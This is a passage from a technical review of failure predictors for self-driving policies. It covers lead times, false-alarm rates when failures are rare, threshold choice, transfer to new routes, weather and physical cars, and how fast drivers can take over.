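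Jeon and colleagues tested whether these internal forecasts affect the car's plan by altering the activations for one vehicle so that the probe placed it elsewhere. They then checked whether the plan decoded from later activations changed too. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for a third model, SMART. In most of these cases, the researchers had moved the other vehicle into the car's path. They corrected a wrong forecast in only 34 of the 181 cases. The results suggest that the policies often use their forecasts, so a late or wrong forecast can cause a bad plan.

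This favours an independent predictor for some failures. The dangerous vehicle's position was already in the policy's input, and a separate model could have used it to predict the conflict earlier. A probe works better when the policy's internal state encodes a danger but its plan has not yet changed.

### The experiment that would decide it

The studies so far leave out a closed-loop test in which the predictors differ only in the information they receive. It could work as follows:

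1. Let one policy drive several hundred simulated routes, and record its collisions and violations.
2. Train a predictor on everything available from outside: the car's motion, the command, recent plans, detected objects and forecasts for other road users.
3. Train the same kind of predictor on all of that plus the policy's tokens, with the same labels, including SRP's three failure types.
4. Train another on the outside information plus the output of a separate camera network.
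5. Test them on new routes at the same false positive rate, and compare how many failures each one catches.

The researchers would need to report results for turns and straight driving separately, so that no predictor could do well just by detecting turns. They should also count failures caused by undetected objects separately, because a separate camera network should help most with those.

If the tokens add nothing even with a larger and better-designed probe, developers could monitor a policy without access to its internal state. If the tokens help only when the policy has detected the danger, a car would need both the probe and the separate camera network.

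## How much warning do predictors give, and at what cost in false alarms?

Published lead times range from under a second to seven seconds, but they depend heavily on how the researchers labelled and scored their recordings. False alarms matter more when failures are rarer. If a car failed once an hour, a predictor with the error rates of BMW's best model would give about 54 false alarms an hour, and fewer than one warning in 60 would be correct.

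### How labels limit the lead time

A warning can count as correct only if it comes after the test's labels begin. Kuhn used ten-second recordings and three-second samples, so the longest warning the test could measure was seven seconds. One-second samples would have raised that limit to nine seconds, but they produced a less accurate model.

The signs of trouble may appear earlier than that. On average, the car's planned paths were already becoming shorter and more sharply curved at the start of the ten seconds. Either some disengagements can be predicted more than ten seconds ahead, or disengagements happen on difficult stretches of road. Longer recordings would show when these changes begin.

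The labels for SRP, the probe by Liang and colleagues, cover only the last two seconds before a crash. If its score crosses the threshold five seconds before a crash and stays there, SRP gets credit for a lead time of two seconds, and the 60 frames from the first three seconds of the alarm count as false positives.

Grewal and colleagues predicted failures no more than three seconds ahead because that had been enough time to avoid a failure at 30 mph in earlier work with the same simulator. They report recall separately at one, two and three seconds, which is more informative than an average lead time.

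### Longest, average and penalised lead times

Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella say SelfOracle warns of failures "up to 6 seconds in advance", which is roughly the longest gap they tried between the scored images and the failure. Its 77% recall comes from tests with a fixed gap of 50 frames, a little over four seconds. Neither time is an average, and the paper doesn't say how early the first alarm usually came.

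An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Out of ten failures, a predictor warns six seconds before one, two seconds before each of two others, and one second before each of four more, and it misses the remaining three. It has predicted failures "up to six seconds" ahead, but its average lead time for the seven it caught is two seconds, and the median is one second.

Penalised lead time counts each missed failure as zero:

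pLead = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

The average warning time per failure is ΣΔᵢ/N, where N is the number of failures and Δᵢ is the time from the earliest credited warning to failure i, or zero if there was no such warning. In the example, it is 14/10, or 1.4 seconds. It equals event recall multiplied by the average lead time over the failures caught.

This measure prevents a predictor from scoring well by warning early about only a few easy failures, but it can also hide important differences. A predictor that catches half of all failures two seconds ahead and one that catches all of them one second ahead both score one second. If the car needs 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision, the first could prevent half the failures and the second none.

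Liang and colleagues also scored the same trained probes with shorter and longer windows. The table gives the penalised lead time, counting only the first failure on each route.

| Policy | 1-second window | 2-second window | 3-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.38 s | 0.70 s | 0.98 s |
| UniAD | 0.54 s | 1.12 s | 1.71 s |
| VAD | 0.56 s | 1.23 s | 1.67 s |

The lead time grows almost in proportion to the window. On UniAD it is always a little over half the window's length. The lead time grows because a longer window counts earlier alarms as correct, not because the probe improves.

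SRP's penalised lead time was also longer on routes with rule violations or collisions with fixed objects than on routes with collisions with vehicles or pedestrians. Guardrails and red lights don't move, which probably makes the danger visible for longer.

### What chance alone would achieve

A two-second window contains 40 frames at SRP's rate of 20 per second. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of the 40 about 87% of the time, which is a higher event recall than SRP achieved on any of the three policies. The random monitor's penalised lead time would be 1.17 seconds.

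Real alarms come in clusters, so this comparison is too harsh. If the random monitor's flagged frames came in two-second runs, it would catch only about 10% of failures. Liang and colleagues don't report how SRP's alarms cluster, so its event recall and lead time are hard to judge on their own. Its frame recall is better evidence of skill. At thresholds that flagged no more than 5% of safe frames, SRP flagged 30% to 56% of pre-failure frames, depending on the policy.

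*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot arms, includes a comparison with random alarms. In one group of tests, a random alarm came too late in about 73% of the failures from which the robot could have recovered. In some of these tests, a trained monitor's timing was no better.

Elapsed time can also inflate a score. All 262 failures in *RESCUE* ran to the limit of 220 steps, so a long run was a sign of failure. *EgoOddball* (2026) notes that a simple counter reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.000 in *RESCUE*. The score of another monitor, which tracked the robot's progress, fell from 0.979 to 0.637 in a control that allowed only early observations. *EgoOddball* recommends comparing alarms over the same observation window for every run. BMW's recordings already allow this, because every sequence lasts ten seconds.

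### False alarms when failures are rare

In Kuhn's balanced test, a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 15% mean that about 85% of warnings are correct. On the road, where failures are rare, a much smaller share of warnings would be correct at the same rates.

Take one hour of driving with one failure, and divide it into 360 ten-second windows, one of which precedes the failure:

1. The expected number of correct warnings is 1 × 0.86 = 0.86.
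2. The expected number of false alarms is 359 × 0.15, or about 54.
3. Precision is 0.86/(0.86 + 53.85), or about 1.6%.

For half the warnings to be correct, false alarms and correct warnings must be equally common. This requires 359 × the false positive rate (FPR) = 0.86, which gives an FPR of 0.24%, about a sixtieth of the actual rate.

| Failures | False alarms per hour | False alarms per correct warning | Precision | FPR at which half the warnings are correct |
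|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per hour | 54 | 63 | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| One per 10 hours | 54 | 628 | 0.16% | 0.024% |
| One per 100 hours | 54 | 6,279 | 0.016% | 0.0024% |

The predictor in the last row could raise only one false alarm every 116 hours if half its warnings were to be correct. Even one failure per 100 hours is frequent for a mature test fleet. The US average cited in *DRARL* is one disengagement per 47,000 km, or one every 940 hours at 50 km/h.

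The calculation assumes windows are independent, so each flagged window is a separate alarm. But a long construction site might cause ten flagged windows in a row, which a driver would experience as one alarm. The calculation also uses ten-second windows, while Kuhn measured the rate on overlapping three-second samples. If any brief peak within a window could set off the alarm, there would be more than 54 alarms an hour.

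SelfOracle's precision of 28% in changed weather also depended on frequent failures. About one in 17 scored windows preceded a failure. At one failure per hour, the same recall (77%) and false positive rate (11.9%) would give a precision of about 0.5%.

### From flagged frames to alarms

A frame-level false positive rate of 5% means the alarm is on for 5% of safe driving time, or three minutes in every hour. At 20 frames a second, that is 3,600 flagged frames. They could form one three-minute alarm, 90 two-second alarms, or 3,600 single-frame alarms, which would have very different effects on a driver despite the identical rate.

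Smoothing the score removes isolated spikes but delays the alarm. Kuhn's three-second filter suits a test that looks seven seconds ahead. If SRP used the same filter, most of its two-second window could pass before the average crossed the threshold.

A persistence rule sounds the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. Requiring ten frames at 20 per second delays every alarm by at least 0.45 seconds. On DriveTransformer, SRP's average lead time over the failures it caught was about 1.4 seconds, so this rule would cut the average warning to less than a second.

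*OGAM* (2026), another study of robot arms, uses a much stricter rule. Its monitor stops the robot only after the warning signal has lasted three seconds. It caught 87% to 100% of failures, depending on the robot's policy, and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs. The rule works there because the failures develop slowly, and the median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into the run. If a warning signal began inside SRP's two-second window, a three-second rule could not raise the alarm before the window ended.

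*OGAM* also reports false stops as a share of whole runs, so the number per hour depends on how long a run lasts. If each run lasted 30 seconds, a rate of 4% would mean about five false stops an hour.

Counting a continuous alarm only once can change the figures even more. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues dropped repeat alarms that directly followed a false one, reasoning that the car would already be responding. In changed conditions, a version of SelfOracle that never raised an alarm had 16,242 safe windows, but the best version at its looser threshold had only 8,649. If the missing windows were all repeat alarms, as the rule implies, the alarm was on in 53% of safe windows, compared with the reported false positive rate of 11.9%.

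On that reading, a new false alarm began about every 47 seconds of safe driving, rather than every 25 seconds as the reported rate suggests, but each lasted much longer. DeepRoad's alarm would have been on in 28% of safe windows. The two tools' reported false positive rates are close, at 11.9% and 9.7%, but SelfOracle's higher recall came with almost twice as much time under alarm as DeepRoad's.

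### Thresholds chosen before and after the test

Liang and colleagues report SRP's results in two ways. In the main comparison, they chose each threshold on the test routes, to flag as many pre-failure frames as possible while flagging no more than 5% of safe ones. A car on the road can't do this, because nobody knows in advance which frames precede a failure. In a supplementary comparison, they chose thresholds on separate validation routes and kept them fixed for the test.

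The table compares SRP with temporal consistency, which measures how much the policy's recent plans and controls have changed.

| Policy | Monitor | Event recall, test threshold | pLead, test threshold | FPR, fixed threshold | Event recall, fixed threshold | pLead, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.505 | 0.633 s | 4.30% | 0.601 | 0.705 s |
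| DriveTransformer | SRP | 0.497 | 0.701 s | 5.20% | 0.437 | 0.619 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.573 | 0.768 s | 4.79% | 0.557 | 0.726 s |
| UniAD | SRP | 0.725 | 1.124 s | 5.65% | 0.765 | 1.158 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.723 | 1.159 s | 4.35% | 0.698 | 1.072 s |
| VAD | SRP | 0.713 | 1.229 s | 5.77% | 0.812 | 1.397 s |

With thresholds chosen on the test routes, SRP has the longest penalised lead time on all three policies. With fixed thresholds, temporal consistency beats SRP on DriveTransformer, catching 60.1% of failures to SRP's 43.7%, with fewer false positives. When SRP does warn, it warns earlier, about 1.4 seconds before the failure compared with 1.2, but this doesn't make up for the failures it misses.

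SRP still leads on UniAD and VAD, partly because it flags more safe frames. On VAD, it flagged 5.77% of safe frames, compared with 4.35% for temporal consistency.

The reversal on DriveTransformer may be partly due to chance. The test had only 44 routes, each with at most one scored failure, so the gap in event recall is about seven failures at most. With the fixed threshold, temporal consistency flagged fewer pre-failure frames than before (12.6% instead of 14.5%) but caught more failures. Raising the threshold on a single set of scores can't have that effect, so the figures are probably averages over several runs with different thresholds.

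Some monitors depend far more on the choice of threshold. Task-Aware Risk, which estimates how errors about other road users would affect the plan, caught 73.9% of VAD's failures with the test threshold and 20.6% with the fixed one.

A fixed threshold can also produce far more false alarms than intended. *RESCUE* set one monitor's threshold for a false alarm rate of 5% on validation data, but the rate in the test was 26.5%. SRP's thresholds held up much better, with false positive rates between 5.2% and 5.8%.

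SRP's advantage also shrinks against a stronger competitor, a classifier trained on the same information as temporal consistency. Even with test thresholds, SRP's penalised lead time was only 0.014 seconds longer than the classifier's on DriveTransformer and 0.026 seconds longer on VAD, both less than a single 0.05-second frame. On UniAD, it was about a third of a second longer.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

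The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. Let p be the probability of a failure given the predictor's current score, C_M the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Suppose, for now, that every correct warning prevents the failure at no cost. Staying silent then costs p × C_M on average, and warning costs (1 − p) × C_F. Warning is cheaper when

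p > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

If a miss does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the predictor should warn whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. Low precision is therefore not always a reason to reject a predictor, if false alarms really do so little harm compared with misses.

The formula requires a true probability, and most predictors don't provide one. Kuhn's models were trained on data in which half the sequences were failures, so their scores are far too high to be probabilities of failure in ordinary driving. Dividing the odds of a score s, s/(1 − s), by the number of safe windows per failure gives the corrected odds. With one failure per hour, the best threshold on the original score satisfies s/(1 − s) = 359/500, so s is 0.42. With one failure per 100 hours and the same costs, it is 0.986. A threshold that suits an unreliable policy would therefore produce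 far too many alarms on a better one.

Kuhn lowered his motion model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 because he considered misses more dangerous than false alarms. By this calculation, 0.45 is the best choice at one failure per hour if a miss costs about 440 times as much as a false alarm. At one failure per 100 hours, the ratio would have to be about 44,000. (This assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities for the balanced data. Kuhn himself warns that the raw outputs of neural networks tend to be overconfident.)

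Evaluation scores also weight misses against false alarms. The F3 score that Grewal and colleagues use is 10TP/(10TP + 9FN + FP), where TP is the number of failures caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. One miss therefore counts as much as nine false alarms. A developer who considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm might rank the same predictors differently.

A predictor is less useful if its warnings come late. If only half of the correct warnings come early enough to prevent the failure, C_M in the formula must be halved, which raises the threshold in the example from 0.2% to 0.4%. *RESCUE* estimated that acting on one monitor's alarms cost more than it saved, even though the monitor's false alarm rate was only 2.3%.

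### Which results are comparable

The table lists the main studies with their own definitions and units. For SRP and temporal consistency, it uses the fixed thresholds.

| Study and predictor | Failure | False positives | Recall | Lead time | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues | Speed or steering differs from the human's | Not given | Not given | 2 s | Road recordings, open loop |
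| Fridman and colleagues | Autopilot disengagement | One-second windows, 9.6% average error | Not given separately | Within 5 s | Road recordings |
| Michelmore and colleagues, dropout | Crash | 28% of samples | 73% of samples | 3 s | Udacity simulator |
| Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, SelfOracle | Collision or leaving the road | 11.9% of three-second windows, without repeats | 77% of failures | About 4–7 s | Udacity simulator, changed conditions |
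| Kuhn, all three inputs | Disengagement | Under 15% of samples | Over 86% of failures | 7 s | Road recordings |
| Grewal and colleagues, ensemble of five | Leaving the road | One-second windows, rate not given | 84% of windows | 3 s | Udacity simulator |
| Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle | Leaving the road | One-second windows, rate not given | 64% of windows | 3 s | Udacity simulator |
| Grewal and colleagues, ThirdEye | Leaving the road | One-second windows, rate not given | 82% of windows | 3 s | Udacity simulator |
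| Liang and colleagues, SRP on UniAD | Collision, violation or route deviation | 5.7% of frames | 77% of failures | 1.16 s, penalised | CARLA, closed loop |
| Liang and colleagues, temporal consistency on UniAD | Collision, violation or route deviation | 4.8% of frames | 56% of failures | 0.73 s, penalised | CARLA, closed loop |
| Cheng and colleagues, own monitor | Collision on a highway | 5% of frames | 47% of frames | Up to 3 s | CARLA with Apollo |
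| Cheng and colleagues, SelfOracle | Collision on a highway | 5% of frames | 31% of frames | Up to 3 s | CARLA with Apollo |
| *BATON*, anticipation models | Driver's takeover | One alarm per hour | At most 2% of takeovers | At least 1 s | Road recordings |

Only rows from the same study are comparable. Cheng and colleagues' two rows are the most directly comparable, because both monitors were tested on the same collisions at the same false positive rate. Grewal and colleagues' three rows come from the same simulated drives, but each tool used its own best threshold, and their precision differs widely. In Liang and colleagues' two rows, SRP flagged slightly more safe frames.

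Comparisons between studies can mislead even when the predictor is the same. SelfOracle appears three times in the table, with recalls of 77%, 64% and 31%. The kind of failure, the unit of counting and the distance from the failure all changed between those tests, so the fall in recall cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

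## Do predictors work on new routes, in new weather and on physical cars?

SRP, the probe by Liang and colleagues, ranked risk about as well on new simulated routes as on its original test routes. There is less evidence that predictors work in new weather. The studies that transferred predictions from a simulator to a physical car used small model cars, and the predictions were about which test runs would fail, not when. A software update may be the hardest change for a predictor to handle, because it changes the failures being predicted.

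### Ranking and threshold

New conditions can stop a predictor from scoring the moments before a failure higher than safe ones. They can also shift all the scores together, which preserves the ranking but makes the old threshold wrong.

Suppose a predictor scores safe moments at about 0.2 and pre-failure moments at about 0.6, and sounds an alarm above 0.4. If fog adds 0.3 to every score, ROC-AUC stays the same because the ranking is unchanged, but safe moments now score 0.5 and the alarm sounds almost constantly. Engineers can fix this easily by recording uneventful driving in fog and raising the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. If fog instead changes the ranking, so that some safe moments score higher than pre-failure ones, engineers usually need examples of failures in fog to fix it.

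| Change | What could spoil the ranking | What could make only the threshold wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New place | The policy fails on a road layout absent from the training data. | Unfamiliar scenery raises every score. |
| New weather or light | The policy fails for a new reason, such as glare. | Rain or darkness alters every image. |
| Simulator to physical car | Failures have causes that the simulator lacks, such as tyre slip. | Sensor noise raises every score. |
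| Different or updated policy | The policy fails in different scenes. | The same failures become rarer or more common. |

### New routes in the same simulator

Liang and colleagues trained SRP on Bench2Drive routes and then tested it on 220 new ones and on 20 routes from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving contest in the same simulator. They left the policies, the probes and the alarm thresholds unchanged. The table compares the results with those of the original test. The false positive rate (FPR) is calculated per frame.

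| Policy | Routes | ROC-AUC | FPR | Event recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Original test | 0.833 | 5.20% | 0.437 |
| DriveTransformer | New Bench2Drive | 0.807 | 6.36% | 0.723 |
| DriveTransformer | Leaderboard | 0.769 | 2.88% | 0.684 |
| UniAD | Original test | 0.868 | 5.65% | 0.765 |
| UniAD | New Bench2Drive | 0.864 | 5.53% | 0.719 |
| UniAD | Leaderboard | 0.829 | 5.56% | 0.500 |
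| VAD | Original test | 0.853 | 5.77% | 0.812 |
| VAD | New Bench2Drive | 0.923 | 2.66% | 0.690 |
| VAD | Leaderboard | 0.878 | 2.78% | 0.647 |

The ranking held up well. The largest fall in ROC-AUC was 0.064, for DriveTransformer on the Leaderboard routes, and VAD's ROC-AUC rose on both sets.

On the new Bench2Drive routes, the probe for VAD still ranked frames well, but its old threshold was too strict. ROC-AUC rose to 0.923, yet the probe caught fewer failures than in the original test and flagged only about half as many safe frames. When Liang and colleagues chose a new threshold that allowed up to 5% false positives, event recall went back up to 0.793.

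Event recall is the least reliable column. Each route has at most one scored failure, so the 20 Leaderboard routes have at most 20, and catching or missing one changes event recall by at least five percentage points. DriveTransformer's rise from 0.437 to 0.723 also suggests that differences in difficulty between the sets of routes affect event recall more than any loss from transfer does.

These tests changed the routes but not the simulator or the cameras, and the main results don't separate unfamiliar towns from new routes through familiar ones. The benchmark *Fail2Drive* (2026) could isolate such effects. It pairs each changed route with a familiar one at the same location and with the same traffic, so any difference in driving comes from the change. It is designed to test policies, but it would suit predictors too.

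Sinha and colleagues' image-based check raised false alarms on new routes, which suggests that predictors responding to scenery may generalize less well than SRP.

### Other towns, heavy weather and a modular stack

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present Foresee, which looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended safely. Its purpose is to help testers find hidden failures, not to warn a moving car. In its best configuration it works as follows:

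1. Find the other road users who came close to the car, meaning within 10 metres for vehicles and 50 metres for pedestrians.
2. Keep those who crossed the car's path. For the rest, vary the car's speed and turning rate slightly, and keep anyone who would then have been within two metres.
3. Rank these encounters by risk, and cut a ten-second clip around each of the top four.
4. Run four variations of each clip, with a different model of vehicle or a change in the other vehicle's steering, and count the collisions.

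Naziri and Stocco developed Foresee in one CARLA town with two end-to-end policies, InterFuser and TransFuser. The clips Foresee selected produced 122 collisions on average, compared with 88 for clips selected by SelfOracle and 53 for randomly selected clips. Most of the advantage came from InterFuser, where the counts were 94, 65 and 33. The advantage was much smaller with TransFuser, where the counts were 28, 23 and 21.

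In four other towns, Foresee found 291 collisions in 2,386 test cases, or 12%, compared with 7% in the first town. The rate varied widely. For example, in one town 29% of InterFuser's test cases ended in a collision, but only one of TransFuser's 143 did. Naziri and Stocco present this as evidence that Foresee generalises, but they did not run SelfOracle or random selection in the other towns, so the higher rate may mean that Foresee's ranking also works there or that those towns have more near misses.

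The weather test has the same gap. Naziri and Stocco ran clips in heavy cloud, fog and rain without changing the other vehicles, and 46 of 776 ended in a collision. Fog also can't degrade Foresee's input, because the simulator supplies exact positions and speeds. A real car would have to estimate them with perception software, which can make errors in fog.

SelfOracle depends on the image. Its extra false alarms in changed weather could come from a shift in the scores, a worse ranking or both.

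Foresee also ran on the modular stack Apollo and found 30 failures in 144 test cases. In 21 of the failures, the car hit an object such as a pole or a wall. When another vehicle edged into its lane, Apollo swerved too sharply, began to weave and eventually left the lane. The car often crashed into something that Foresee's ranking did not take into account. A forecaster based on the paths of other road users can therefore correctly flag a dangerous moment even when the car goes on to hit something else.

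### From a simulator to a small physical car

A predictor trained on simulated crashes has to work on physical cars despite the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, uses this term for any discrepancy between a simulated representation and its real counterpart.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured this gap in *Mind the Gap!* with a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale model car that drove at about 5 km/h on an 11-metre track with no traffic. They built a digital twin of the car and the track, and matched the simulated camera to the real one. They then trained three steering network designs, each once on simulated laps and once on real ones.

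In normal driving, steering angles in the simulator and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but the car's position in the lane differed and the physical car took a less smooth path. Uncertainty, measured with Monte Carlo dropout, was higher on the physical car, though the difference was negligible for one network and large for another. A threshold set in the simulator could therefore produce too many false alarms on the physical car.

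The researchers then corrupted the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. In 58% of the 285 pairs of tests, the simulated and physical cars got the same severity score. The physical car did worse in 27% and better in 15%. Under attacks designed to fool the steering network, the physical car sometimes did better than the simulated one and never did worse.

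The physical car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed. To see whether uncertainty in the simulator could have identified those 25, the researchers flagged every test with above-median uncertainty. This caught 21 of the 25 failures but also flagged 21 of the 61 tests that the physical car passed. Half of the warnings were correct, compared with 29% if they had flagged every test.

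The ranking carried over in part, mainly for DAVE-2. On that network, the method caught 14 of 16 failures and flagged 4 of 21 safe tests. On the other two networks, it caught 7 of 9 failures but flagged 17 of 40 safe tests. The method missed 4 of the 21 severe failures, or 19%. The paper gives this rate as 5% because it divides by all 86 tests.

Uncertainty may also have measured little more than how badly the researchers had corrupted the image. The simulator and the physical car used different networks, so the simulator network's uncertainty can't have come from the physical car's own weaknesses. Comparing uncertainty with the known level of corruption would show how much uncertainty adds. The method also averages uncertainty over a whole lap, so it gives no lead time before a failure.

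### Failures that the simulator lacks

*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested a predictor on a small racing car called F1-Tenth. Before each run, the predictor used the planned speed and the width of a winding path to estimate whether the car would stray too far. A version trained only in simulation caught 36% of the real failures and raised no false alarms. After also training on 30 real runs, it classified all 20 test runs correctly.

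The simulation did not model tyre slip realistically, so the real car began to fail at much lower speeds than the simulated one. Both versions of the predictor rated fast runs on wide curves as the riskiest. The simulation was therefore right about which conditions raised the risk, but it put the speed at which failures began too high. A lower threshold might have corrected much of that error.

The same paper describes a robot arm that had to push a block into place. The simulation-only predictor caught 11% of the real failures. A lower threshold would probably have helped less here, because many of the failures happened when the real arm couldn't reach parts of the table. The simulator left out that limit, so the simulated runs gave no sign that those positions were risky. With 20 real runs added, the predictor caught 89% of failures, but the share of safe runs it classified correctly fell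 from 91% to 82%.

Perception errors can also cause failures that don't appear in simulation. In one scenario in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a modular system failed in the real world but not in simulation. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of obstacles, it succeeded in every real run too. The simulator had supplied ideal inputs, which hid the perception errors. A predictor trained on that simulator's failures would have had no examples of this kind of failure.

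Driving policies can also keep their safety ranking when their absolute performance changes. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), policies trained in CARLA performed worse when the researchers replaced their inputs and controls with ones a real car could use. The policy that was safest in the simulator was still the safest after this change, and a test on a full-size car confirmed this.

### Translating images between the two worlds

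One way to narrow the gap is to make simulated images look real. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella needed this for a practical reason, because the physical car couldn't measure its own position in the lane. They used CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to translate between two sets of images without needing matching pairs:

1. Collect about 5,400 simulated and 6,600 real images of the track.
2. Train CycleGAN to turn the simulated images into realistic ones.
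3. Keep the exact lane position that the simulator recorded for each image.
4. Train another network to estimate lane position from the realistic images, and run it on real ones.

On real images, the average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the width of the road. The same steps could in principle produce training data for a failure predictor, with "crash within two seconds" as the label instead of lane position. The study did not test this. Translation would also change only how the scene looks, so it would not have given the simulated F1-Tenth car realistic tyres.

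### Retraining a monitor on ordinary driving

A monitor that learns from normal driving can keep learning after its release. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven weighted retraining for predicting safety-critical failures in autonomous driving systems*, start from a simple observation. If SelfOracle raises an alarm but the car drives well, the image was probably harmless and belongs in the monitor's idea of normal. As Stocco and Tonella point out, such images need no human labels, because an autoencoder only learns to rebuild them. Their method has four steps:

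1. Record each image's reconstruction error, along with a measure of how well the car is driving. This is either the steering network's uncertainty or the car's distance from the middle of the lane.
2. If the reconstruction error is above the alarm threshold but the driving measure is good, store the image as a likely false alarm.
3. Retrain the autoencoder, giving more weight to images that it rebuilds badly.
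4. Set a new threshold for the accepted false alarm rate, and replace the old monitor.

The retraining minimises Σ wᵢ × (reconstruction error of image i), where wᵢ is the weight of image i. An image with a weight of 300 counts ten times as much as one with a weight of 30, so the retraining focuses mainly on images the network has not yet learned to reconstruct.

On three sunny tracks in the Udacity simulator, this cut likely false alarms from an average of 149 frames per track to 11 with uncertainty as the driving measure, and to 3 with lane position. The researchers kept the old threshold for this count, so the reduction did not come from making the alarm less sensitive. In rain, which was new to the monitor, ROC-AUC for predicting failures up to three seconds ahead rose from 0.84 to 0.95.

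The experiments tested something narrower than the adaptation to changing conditions that the method's title suggests. All the retraining images came from sunny drives, and the false alarms came from scenes that were rare in the original training data. Rain appeared only as a cause of failure. It is still unknown whether the monitor would learn not to raise alarms in light rain that the car handles well.

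Retraining can also make a network worse at handling images it handled well before. To check for this, Stocco and Tonella measured how much the error changed on images that the autoencoder had already rebuilt well. The average change was 39 for one version, compared with alarm thresholds of 253 to 326, and 44 for an earlier method that duplicated the difficult images and discarded many easy ones.

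The bigger danger is that the monitor comes to depend on the policy it supervises. If a steering network is wrong with high confidence, or the car gets through a dangerous scene by luck, the method labels the scene as normal driving, and the monitor becomes less likely to flag similar scenes. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge this risk, although it did not cause problems in their experiments.

### Why a predictor goes stale after an update

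A failure predictor trained on recorded failures learns the weaknesses of one version of the software. The table gives invented figures for a fleet that drives the same distance before and after an update. The predictor catches 80% of failures at left turns and in construction zones but none during merging, because the old software never failed when merging.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
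| Failures at left turns | 60 | 10 |
| Failures at construction zones | 40 | 40 |
| Failures while merging | 0 | 20 |
| Failures caught | 80 of 100 | 40 of 70 |
| False alarms | 80 | 120 |
| Precision | 50% | 25% |

The software has improved, but the share of failures the predictor misses has risen from 20% to 43%. The predictor also raises 40 more false alarms, all at left turns that the car used to get wrong. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the predictor was trained on no failed merges and still rates left turns as dangerous.

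Real updates can change failure rates this much. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a publicly released planner to a new vehicle and city. Standard further training raised its open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The training scored complete plans, whereas the car carries out only the start of each plan before making a new one. A small speed error at the start of a plan could therefore recur with every new plan and build up.

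A training method that took this into account raised the planner's closed-loop success rate from 82.2% to 95.2%, cutting its failures by almost three-quarters. Zhu and colleagues did not test a failure predictor, but one trained on the original planner would have had to predict many more collisions after the first update and far fewer failures of any kind after the second.

Retraining the policy may change what the numbers in its tokens represent, which is a further problem for probes. SRP's ranking could then become much less accurate even if the policy still failed in the same scenes. Speed and planned path keep their meaning after an update, so a predictor based on these outputs should be less affected by retraining. Liang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each policy and kept the policies fixed in their transfer tests, so their results do not measure this effect.

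Replacing an outdated predictor is fairly easy in a simulator, where the new driving software can drive the same routes again, but it takes much longer on the road. BMW's recordings took six months to collect, and if the software had changed every month, most of the disengagements would have come from versions no longer in use. A better policy also fails less often, so new examples of failure take longer to collect.

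### When the cameras change

Moving software to another vehicle can change its behaviour as much as updating it can. Zhu and colleagues took a released network that detects vehicles from several cameras and ran it on a car with five cameras. Even with the correct position and angle of each camera, the network's mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, was only 0.041.

Part of the cause was that the network had learned to associate each row of the image with a position on the road. When a camera is mounted at a different height, the same patch of road appears in a different row. The new car also recorded images at a different rate, which distorted the network's estimates of speed. Zhu and colleagues converted the new images to look like images from the original cameras, then corrected the network's assumptions about rows and timing. The score rose to 0.420 without retraining.

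Before that correction, a predictor that relies on the policy's list of detected objects would have had almost no usable input. A probe would have received distorted tokens, and an image-based monitor such as SelfOracle might have flagged every view from the new cameras as unfamiliar. Converting the images might also help such a monitor, but developers would still need to check its threshold on the new car.

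## Can a person take over in the time a warning gives?

In experiments, drivers take 2.7 seconds on average to intervene after a request or a sudden hazard, and more than a second longer with a phone in their hand. SRP gives at most two seconds of warning, which is too short for many drivers to touch the brake. The seven seconds Kuhn tested would give most drivers time to start braking or steering. A remote assistant needs seconds just to answer, and companies do not rely on remote staff to avoid collisions.

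### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies yielded 520 averages for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

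That spread describes groups, and individual drivers can be much slower than their group's average. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that collisions come from the outliers. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was 1.123 times the median because a few slow drivers pulled it up. The last column of the table is a rough estimate based on that ratio, and it assumes that individual times follow a log-normal curve with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

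| Lead time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h | Drivers who have not yet intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14 m | 36 m | 97% |
| 2 s | 28 m | 72 m | 65% |
| 3 s | 42 m | 108 m | 33% |
| 5 s | 69 m | 181 m | 7% |
| 7 s | 97 m | 253 m | 1% |

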